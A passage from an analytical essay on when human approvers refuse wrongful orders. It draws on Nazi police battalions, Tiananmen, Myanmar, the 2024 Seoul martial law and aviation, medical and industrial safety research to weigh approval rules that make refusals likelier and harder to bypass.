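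Trapp's men also had to decide within moments, in front of everyone they served with. Kitterman describes a police officer, Walter Entrich, who had more time. He and his superior had agreed in advance that they would reject any order to execute Jews. When an SS leader asked Entrich in late 1943 whether he would do it, he refused, and his superior supported him. Because of the agreement, Entrich knew at least one person would back him, though one case cannot prove that this made the difference.

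Trapp's offer mattered to the men who accepted it, because they avoided becoming killers. But Browning concludes that it "did not matter", because the battalion killed the Jews anyway. None of the men could stop the killing by refusing, because another policeman could always take his place.

### Did the policemen want to kill?

The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen rejects explanations based on obedience, careers and peer pressure. At a 1996 symposium, published as *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996), he argued that the killers acted willingly because they shared Hitler's view of Jews. He said that officers in at least nine police battalions had told their men they did not have to kill. He also quoted a member of Battalion 101 who recalled that more men had volunteered for the firing squads than the officers needed.

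If Goldhagen is right, few men took up Trapp's offer because few wanted to, and training them to object would not have helped. Browning replied that Goldhagen had thrown out uncorroborated testimony in which perpetrators excused themselves, which left mostly evidence of eagerness. Browning had estimated that 10% to 20% of the battalion's reservists refused to shoot or evaded it. Goldhagen said this figure had no basis in the evidence.

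A suspect who tells a prosecutor that the killing sickened him has an obvious reason to lie, so Goldhagen's caution is understandable. Browning's better evidence comes from Oswald Rufeisen, a Jewish survivor who passed as a Pole and worked as an interpreter at a German police post in Mir, in Belorussia. Rufeisen recalled that three of the 13 policemen there consistently stayed out of operations against Jews, and that nobody seemed to bother them. He described the second in command as a beast, but had the impression that others saw the killing as something dirty.

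Rufeisen had no reason to flatter the policemen, so his account is hard to reconcile with the view that they were all willing killers. Antisemitism could still have made it easier for reluctant men to conform. Browning acknowledged in 1991 that the interrogators had barely asked about antisemitism and that the men had not mentioned it, so its importance at Józefów remains an open question.

An approver who wants to refuse but fears a superior or colleagues has the problem that cockpit training is meant to address. One who believes the victims deserve the violence sees nothing to object to. Even an approver with doubts can stay silent because refusing seems futile. One of Trapp's men said that "without me the Jews were not going to escape." He was right, but he would have been wrong if the killings had required his consent.

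The regime was less tolerant of people who spread their refusal. In November 1941 Lieutenant Nikolaus Hornig refused to have 780 Soviet prisoners shot and told his men that doing so would be a crime. None of them took part in the shooting, though they helped seal off the site. A court convicted him of undermining his troops' fighting spirit, and he was in Buchenwald concentration camp until the end of the war, on an officer's pay. Kitterman attributes the punishment to what Hornig taught his men rather than to his own refusal. A regime that can replace one reluctant man but not a whole unit has reason to punish only those who persuade others.

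An approver at a screen would also not see the victims, a sight that stopped several men at Józefów. One asked to be excused after discovering that he was shooting a mother from the German city of Kassel. The Montreal Review's *Ordinary Men* reproduces a passage in which Browning contrasts such men with officials who scheduled trains or compiled lists and never had to confront the killing. Approving names on a list is much more like the officials' work.

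### A general and a lance corporal

The best-documented refusal to act against protesters came from Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army. On 18 May 1989, he received an order to bring his troops to Beijing to enforce martial law against the Tiananmen Square protests. *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (Human Rights in China, 2025), a transcript of his trial, records his recollection that the order covered 15,000 soldiers and at least 200 armoured vehicles. He told his superiors that the protests were a political matter and that soldiers could not separate good people from bad in a crowd. At the trial, he said that his unit "should resolutely execute" the order but that he personally had been unwilling to participate.

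Xu refused to lead an armed force into the city, but he passed the order on to his army by telephone. The army had not yet opened fire there when he refused. According to Torigian (2026), in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment*, fellow officers persuaded him the next day to lead the troops after all, but the leadership had already decided to remove him. His army set out without him on 20 May, and crowds of residents kept it from the city centre. The crackdown went ahead in June. Xu spent five years in prison and lost his party membership, according to Wikipedia's *Xu Qinxian*.

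Xu was a major general and could not keep his own army out of Beijing, so a low-ranking approver can hardly expect to stop a government by refusing. But his case is weak evidence about whether low-ranking people refuse, because few of them get the chance to argue with generals and hardly any leave a trial transcript.

Some low-ranking people do refuse a direct order to fire. In *'Shoot till they are dead'*, Ghoshal (2021) interviewed Tha Peng, a police lance corporal in Myanmar, who said he and six colleagues disobeyed an order to shoot at protesters on 27 February 2021. He said an officer telephoned the next day to ask whether he would shoot, and he refused again. He resigned and fled to India, leaving his wife and two small daughters behind. Reuters saw his police identity card but could not verify his story. Four other Myanmar policemen had given Indian police a similar account.

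Tha Peng said that 90% of the people in his police station supported the protesters "but there is no leader to unite them". This is one man's impression, but if many of his colleagues did sympathise, fear or isolation kept them from refusing, rather than agreement with the order. Fear of a superior can also silence a first officer, but first officers rarely have to flee the country for speaking up.

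### A clearance withheld in Seoul

Colonel Kim Moon-sang was in much the same position as an approver when South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. Helicopters carrying soldiers to the National Assembly needed Kim's permission to cross Seoul's airspace. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) reports that Kim refused three times because the crews would not say clearly what the flight was for.

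Won credits him with delaying the helicopters by 40 minutes, but the radio log suggests a shorter delay. *On the day martial law was declared* (Kang and Kim, 2026) reports that the helicopters received an order to hold at about 22:59 and clearance 12 minutes later. Won may be counting from the first request at 22:46, when the helicopters had apparently not yet begun preparing to take off. They reached the assembly at 23:40, and lawmakers voted to end martial law at about 01:02. The delay may have helped lawmakers arrive first, but the soldiers still had more than an hour to stop the vote.

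Kim could withhold permission without persuading the pilots or taking over from them, as a first officer might have to. He did not need a motive to oppose the president either, because an unanswered question about the flight was reason enough to refuse. So even if training cannot supply a motive, a rule can sometimes make one unnecessary. But a crew with a plausible cover story might have got through at once, and Kim's refusal only delayed the helicopters, which eventually got clearance.

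The soldiers on the ground were reluctant too. The head of the Capital Defense Command said he had agreed out of confusion when Yoon repeatedly told him to bring the lawmakers out (The Korea Times, 2024). When he then asked his subordinates whether they could do it, they answered that it was hard even to get in, and he did not repeat the order. He had reason to play down his own part, but none of his troops entered the main building.

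His account exposes a weakness in the fourth premise. A president may want force used while the commanders between him and the junior have doubts, so a junior's objection can reach someone who is looking for a reason to stop. Won describes a legal officer, Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, who told her corps that the order it had received was illegal, and the corps did not send troops. Trapp is a counterexample, because he hated his orders and wept over them but still had the battalion carry them out.

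Other soldiers in Seoul stalled. The Korea Times' *Some officers, soldiers resisted martial law orders in their own ways* (2024) gives an opposition lawmaker's account of counterintelligence troops who were sent to seize the election commission's servers but stopped at a convenience store to eat instant noodles. A major who had expressed disbelief at the order was allegedly beaten severely and forced onto the bus. Stalling worked because parliament voted within hours. It would achieve much less against an order that a commander could reissue the next day.

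### Which findings carry over

Most cockpit findings about wording and listening should apply to mistaken targets. A plain statement that a building is a school is as useful to a commander who does not want to bomb one as a plain statement about fuel is to a captain. Many medical students, who were in no danger themselves, objected when a surgeon had asked for their views, so an approver's personal safety is not a good reason to expect silence. That safety may still make an approver less alert, but none of these studies tested this.

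When a superior intends the abuse, the cockpit findings about why juniors keep quiet apply better than the remedies. The men at Józefów worried about their careers and their colleagues' opinions, as airline crews do, and a steep authority gradient can stop someone who already wants to refuse. But stating the facts more clearly does not help when the superior already knows them, and taking the concern up the chain of command may lead to the person who gave the order. Asking what an order is for is still useful, because an abusive order can look routine until someone has to explain it.

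The percentages don't carry over to refusing political violence. Crew members voiced safety concerns in nearly all the accident recordings, but that doesn't show how many approvers would reject a bad target. Browning's figure of 10% to 20% comes from one battalion in a wartime dictatorship, whose men could leave the firing squad without stopping the shooting.

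## Which approval rules make a refusal likelier and harder to bypass?

A refusal is hardest to bypass when every approver must consent and nobody can replace one who refuses. Other rules can make approvers more likely to notice a problem or more willing to refuse, but they help little if a superior can keep asking until somebody agrees. Airlines, oil companies, hospitals and airports have tried related rules, with mixed results.

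### Two ways to combine three approvers

Suppose a hypothetical approver notices half of all wrongful recommendations and refuses 40% of the ones they notice. The approver then refuses 20% of wrongful recommendations overall. This example shows how much the chance of a refusal depends on the rule for combining several approvers' decisions.

If three approvers decide independently and each has a 20% chance of refusing a wrongful recommendation, requiring all three to consent stops about 49% of such recommendations (1 − 0.8³). If a superior may instead ask them in turn until one consents, a recommendation is stopped only when all three refuse, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.2³), or about one-sixtieth as often.

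The second rule would remain weak even with braver approvers. If each of them refused every wrongful recommendation they noticed, all three would still refuse the same one only 12.5% of the time (0.5³).

The 49% is too high if approvers copy one another. Suppose the second and third approvers see the previous decision and copy it half the time. After one consents, the chance that the next consents is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.8), or 90%. The chance that all three consent rises to 0.8 × 0.9², or 65%, so the chance that at least one refuses is only 35%. If they always copy, that chance falls to 20%, the same as with a single approver.

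| How the three approvers decide | Stopped if all must consent | Stopped if one consent is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 49% | 0.8% |
| Copying the previous decision half the time | 35% | 7% |
| Always copying the first decision | 20% | 20% |
| Independently, but all noticing the same half | 39% | 3% |

Imitation helps under the second rule because refusals spread too, as they did when Milgram's participants saw two peers quit.

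The last row covers approvers who never see each other's decisions but read the same file, so they all miss the same errors. Three approvers who saw only the military's label for the school in Minab would have been in this position. Giving one of them an up-to-date map would probably have helped more than adding a fourth approver.

### Does a second check still help?

Cymek (2024) gives similar arithmetic for inspectors in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. If one inspector finds 70% of faults, two independent inspectors should find 91% and three 97.3%. Cymek then tested how far real pairs fall short by having people search for a letter E hidden in images made to resemble mammograms.

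In one experiment, second inspectors saw marks that they believed a partner had made. They spent about 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors, but the second check still helped. In the last quarter of the images, where the supposed partner missed all nine targets, second inspectors found about three, as did people working alone. Pairs found about six between them.

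This is encouraging, but the participants had only one task. In Cymek's earlier research, second inspectors doing several tasks at once checked substantially less when they could see a reliable partner's results. Also, nobody in either study wanted the inspectors to find nothing, whereas a commander may want an approver to consent.

### Missile crews who can outvote a refusal

US nuclear missile crews work under a mixture of the two rules. In *The myth of the big red button*, Wiese explains that both members of a crew must turn keys to cast a launch vote, and that a launch needs votes from two crews. But other crews can override a crew that tries to block an authorised launch, and an aircraft can launch the missiles if all the crews are compromised.

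An officer who refuses to turn a key can withhold one crew's vote but cannot veto the launch. If five crews could vote and any two votes were enough to launch, blocking a launch would take refusals from four crews. The Air Force wants to guarantee launches that the president orders and prevent all others. Its rules guard well against a rogue crew but offer little protection against an unlawful order from the president.

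### A go-around that either pilot can call

Airlines come closer to giving a junior a veto. Fabre explains in The Conversation that if either pilot calls for a go-around, the crew must fly one, whatever the caller's rank. Premium on Safety (2020) reports that crews typically learn that either pilot can make the call until they deploy the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft after touchdown. Under this rule, a first officer does not have to persuade the captain, which the Empire Airlines first officer tried to do with a question.

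The rule is meant to make a refusal harder to bypass. It does not help the first officer notice a problem, and it may not make them much more willing to speak. Fabre reports that first officers call for go-arounds less often than captains do.

Pilots of either rank rarely call for a go-around when they should. Airlines require one if an approach is unstable, meaning the aircraft's speed, height or path is too far outside set limits. Blajev and Curtis (2017) report in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* that crews comply after only about 3% of unstable approaches. Since 3.5% to 4% of all approaches are unstable, crews make roughly one such go-around per thousand approaches. The 3% figure does not measure how often captains disobey a first officer's call, because in most cases neither pilot seems to make one.

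Many of the 2,340 pilots surveyed for the project did not consider the limits realistic. Go-arounds also carry risks, and crews reported that one in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome. Some of the pilots who broke the rule may therefore have judged the risk correctly. But if a rule requires refusal in many cases that look harmless, people get used to ignoring it and may then ignore it in a dangerous case.

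Managers did little to stop this. Blajev and Curtis found them generally disengaged, and only 164 of the 880 visitors to the managers' survey completed it. The project recommends automatic alerts for unstable approaches as potentially the single most effective improvement. An alert could help a first officer notice the problem and give them something besides their own opinion to point to.

Airlines could also change which pilot monitors the other. *Effects of flight crew role assignment on aviation accidents and incidents* (Becker and Ayton, 2024) examined 841 accidents and serious incidents from 2000 to 2020. Significantly more happened with the captain flying and the junior pilot monitoring than with the roles reversed. Captains may take the controls in harder conditions, which could explain the difference, but in 72% of the events the aircraft was airworthy and there was no emergency.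 If rank explains the difference, a junior officer should make the strike recommendation and a senior officer should check it. Juniors would then have less need to refuse, but this would not protect them from a senior who wants the strike.

### Stopping work until someone investigates

Stop-work authority goes further than a right to complain. Sallman and Engler (2022), in *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives*, define it as workers' right to halt unsafe work until someone has thoroughly investigated and addressed the potential hazard. Workers do not have to prove the danger is real before stopping.

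The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013) added stop-work authority to the safety rules for US offshore drilling. *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires companies to let all personnel stop work or decline a task "without fear of reprisal" when there is imminent danger, including danger to people or the environment. A worker can therefore refuse a task that endangers someone else, as an approver would.

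The same safety programme must also include an "ultimate work authority", someone with the final say at the site. If that person can restart the work over the worker's objection, the worker can delay the job but not veto it.

The evidence about why workers do or don't stop a job is better than the evidence about whether the policy prevents accidents. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, found that stopping depends on social and technical circumstances as well as a worker's willingness. The title suggests that one difficulty is having to get the job done after stopping it.

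*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) found that workers stopped often, but mainly to decide how to do the job, and rarely because a procedure prompted them. This suggests that people find it easier to pause and sort out a practical problem than to accuse somebody of doing something dangerous. An approval screen with a "hold for more information" button might therefore be used more than one with only "approve" and "refuse", as long as the act cannot go ahead during the hold.

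### Checklists in the operating theatre

A surgical checklist requires the team to pause at set points and confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. It mainly helps people notice mistakes, but it may also make a nurse more willing to speak, because asking a required question does not imply that the surgeon is careless. A checklist alone does not give the nurse a veto, since the surgeon can hear the answer and carry on.

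*Utilization of surgical safety checklists by urological surgeons in Germany* describes the World Health Organization's early study of the surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals, published in 2009. The death rate fell by almost half, from 1.5% to 0.8%, after the hospitals introduced the checklist.

A 2014 study in Ontario did not reproduce the earlier result. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* reports that the death rate in Ontario fell by only 8.5% in relative terms, which was not statistically significant. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that the study compared 109,341 patients before the change with 106,360 afterwards. A study of that size would almost certainly have detected a halving of the death rate, though it could have missed a small benefit.

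Both studies compared patients before and after the change, so other improvements could have contributed to the declines. Hospitals that join an international study may also use a checklist more carefully than hospitals across a whole province. The title of a review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, fairly describes the evidence.

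The Brazilian heart hospital in the adherence study reported 62% lower mortality with its own checklist. Some of that difference may arise because teams are more likely to skip a checklist in an emergency, when the patient is already more likely to die. Death rates also cannot show whether anyone used the checklist to challenge a surgeon.

People can complete a checklist without checking anything, as nurses sometimes do with compulsory second signatures on drug doses. A nurse quoted in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* said no law required two nurses to check oral medicines, but the children's service had refused to drop the rule. A signature can reassure managers even when it does little for the patient, so they have a reason to keep a rule that staff no longer take seriously.

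### Planting wrong recommendations

Airport baggage screeners rarely see a real bomb, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Many airports therefore use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. The software shows screeners whether they caught each fake and records their scores (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they return to work if their scores are too low.

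Laboratory experiments support the idea. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls. They found more of the real targets when the researchers added test images with known targets and told the students the answers afterwards. The benefit depended on the test targets resembling the real ones. When the experiment used two kinds of target, students showed little sign of improvement on a kind that never appeared in the tests.

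An approver who practised on recommendations to bomb mislabelled hospitals might therefore get better at spotting hospitals but not schools. The method would also need a lot of fakes. In the first experiment, one in six images was a test, which raised the share of images with a target from 10% to 25%. But letters on a screen are much simpler than intelligence files, so approvers might learn more general lessons.

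Screeners can also learn to recognise the tests. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 fakes from their own airport. The screeners rated 34% as having a visible flaw or showing an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. A screener who looks for signs of a fake could score well and still miss a real weapon.

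Planted recommendations would mainly help an approver notice bad ones. They could also test the approver's willingness to refuse if a superior pressed for consent, though an approver who suspected a test would find it easy to refuse. The system would have to prevent anyone from carrying out a planted strike that the approver consented to.

### Protection from reprisal

An approver needs to be protected from punishment for refusing, and to believe that the protection is real. The Germans in Kitterman's cases commonly feared they would be executed for refusing, though none were. Workers with a formal right to stop a job can also doubt that they are protected. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* cites a survey in which many employees feared retaliation if they used that right.

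A junior's own experience may be more convincing than a policy. One nurse told Sur and colleagues about always worrying about retaliation after voicing a concern, but said that the most recent time there had been none, "which makes me trust this provider more." Over a third of the staff who responded had never heard of their hospital's new list of people to call. The copies posted at nursing stations also left out the phone numbers, so a nurse who wanted to take a concern to someone above a doctor might first have had to ask a supervisor for the number.

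A rule can easily forbid a commander from dismissing an approver for refusing, but it is much harder to prevent a bad posting or a lukewarm reference in retaliation. Having someone outside the commander's chain of command assess approvers and decide their promotions would partly address this, as would hiding from the commander which approver refused.

A rule protecting people who refuse would not be enough on its own. The students in Amsterdam knew they could withdraw without penalty, and most still wrote the message. Researchers do not seem to have tested how many more people refuse a superior when such a rule protects them.

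### Refusing without giving a reason

If an approver has to justify a refusal, a superior with more experience and authority can reject the justification. A junior who has only a vague suspicion may then consent because they expect to lose the argument. If a refusal takes effect without a stated reason, the junior does not have to win that argument. The go-around rule works in much the same way, since the crew must climb first and can discuss the call later.

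But explaining a refusal can save more people than refusing alone. An approver who writes "this is a school" may get the building removed from every target list, whereas an unexplained refusal stops only one strike. A reason also helps a commander who has made an honest mistake. The system could let the refusal take effect immediately and invite a reason afterwards, to be read by someone other than the commander. It could also require a reason for each consent, so that approving is no longer the easier choice, though approvers might then paste in the same sentence every time.

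### Publishing how often approvers refuse

Comparing the refusal rate with the error rate can show that an approval step catches few errors. If an independent audit finds that 10% of recommendations are wrong and approvers refuse only 1%, they catch at most a tenth of the errors. Without the audit, the 1% is hard to interpret, because a low refusal rate could also mean that the recommendations are good.

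Airlines offer the nearest precedent. Blajev and Curtis want each airline to set targets for how often crews go around when the rules require it, and managers to follow up every unstable approach that ends in a landing, without punishing the crew. Approval systems could copy this by investigating wrongful consents instead of making those who refuse explain themselves. This would be harder than it is for airlines, which can identify an unstable approach from flight data, because nobody may ever establish whether a strike was wrongful.

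A target refusal rate could also distort decisions, because approvers could meet it by refusing unimportant recommendations and letting the contentious ones through. It would help to publish how often a superior got consent from someone else after a refusal, since that would show whether refusals are being bypassed.

Refusal rates may well not be published in security work. Becker and colleagues note that baggage-screening performance data are classified. A military could argue that publishing its refusal rate would help an enemy predict which targets it would not attack. An inspector or parliamentary committee with access to the secret figures could still notice if approvers never refused anything, but the public would have to trust them to act on what they found.

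### When a refusal costs lives

The military objection to vetoes is that they take time and can block lawful defence. If the aircraft approaching USS Vincennes had been an attacking fighter, a refusal to fire could have led to the deaths of crew members. Commanders are also accountable for protecting their troops, and an approver may know little about the wider battle.

Requiring unanimous consent makes mistaken refusals more common as well as correct ones. Suppose each of three approvers independently refuses 5% of lawful and necessary strikes. They would block about 14% of those strikes (1 − 0.95³) if all three had to consent, but almost none if one consent were enough. A commander with no criminal intent could therefore reasonably prefer to require only one consent.

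Checks also take staff time. Westbrook, Li and Raban (2021) found in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* that double-checking a drug dose took an average of 6.4 minutes. Checking a target properly would usually take longer.

One option is to limit vetoes to decisions that can wait. An approver could veto a planned strike on a fixed building or a demand for repayment of a welfare debt, but not the shooting down of an incoming missile. The building will usually still be there tomorrow, and a government can almost always wait another week to claim a debt.

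Someone has to decide which strikes can wait for approval, but the commanders who reportedly bypassed warnings to save time before the Minab strike would probably have called that strike urgent. Rules written before a war could list the kinds of target that always require consent, and could cancel a recommendation that isn't approved in time instead of letting it go ahead. If a commander could still declare an emergency and strike without the approver's consent, the approver would have no more of a veto than an airline dispatcher, whose objection a captain can override on safety grounds.
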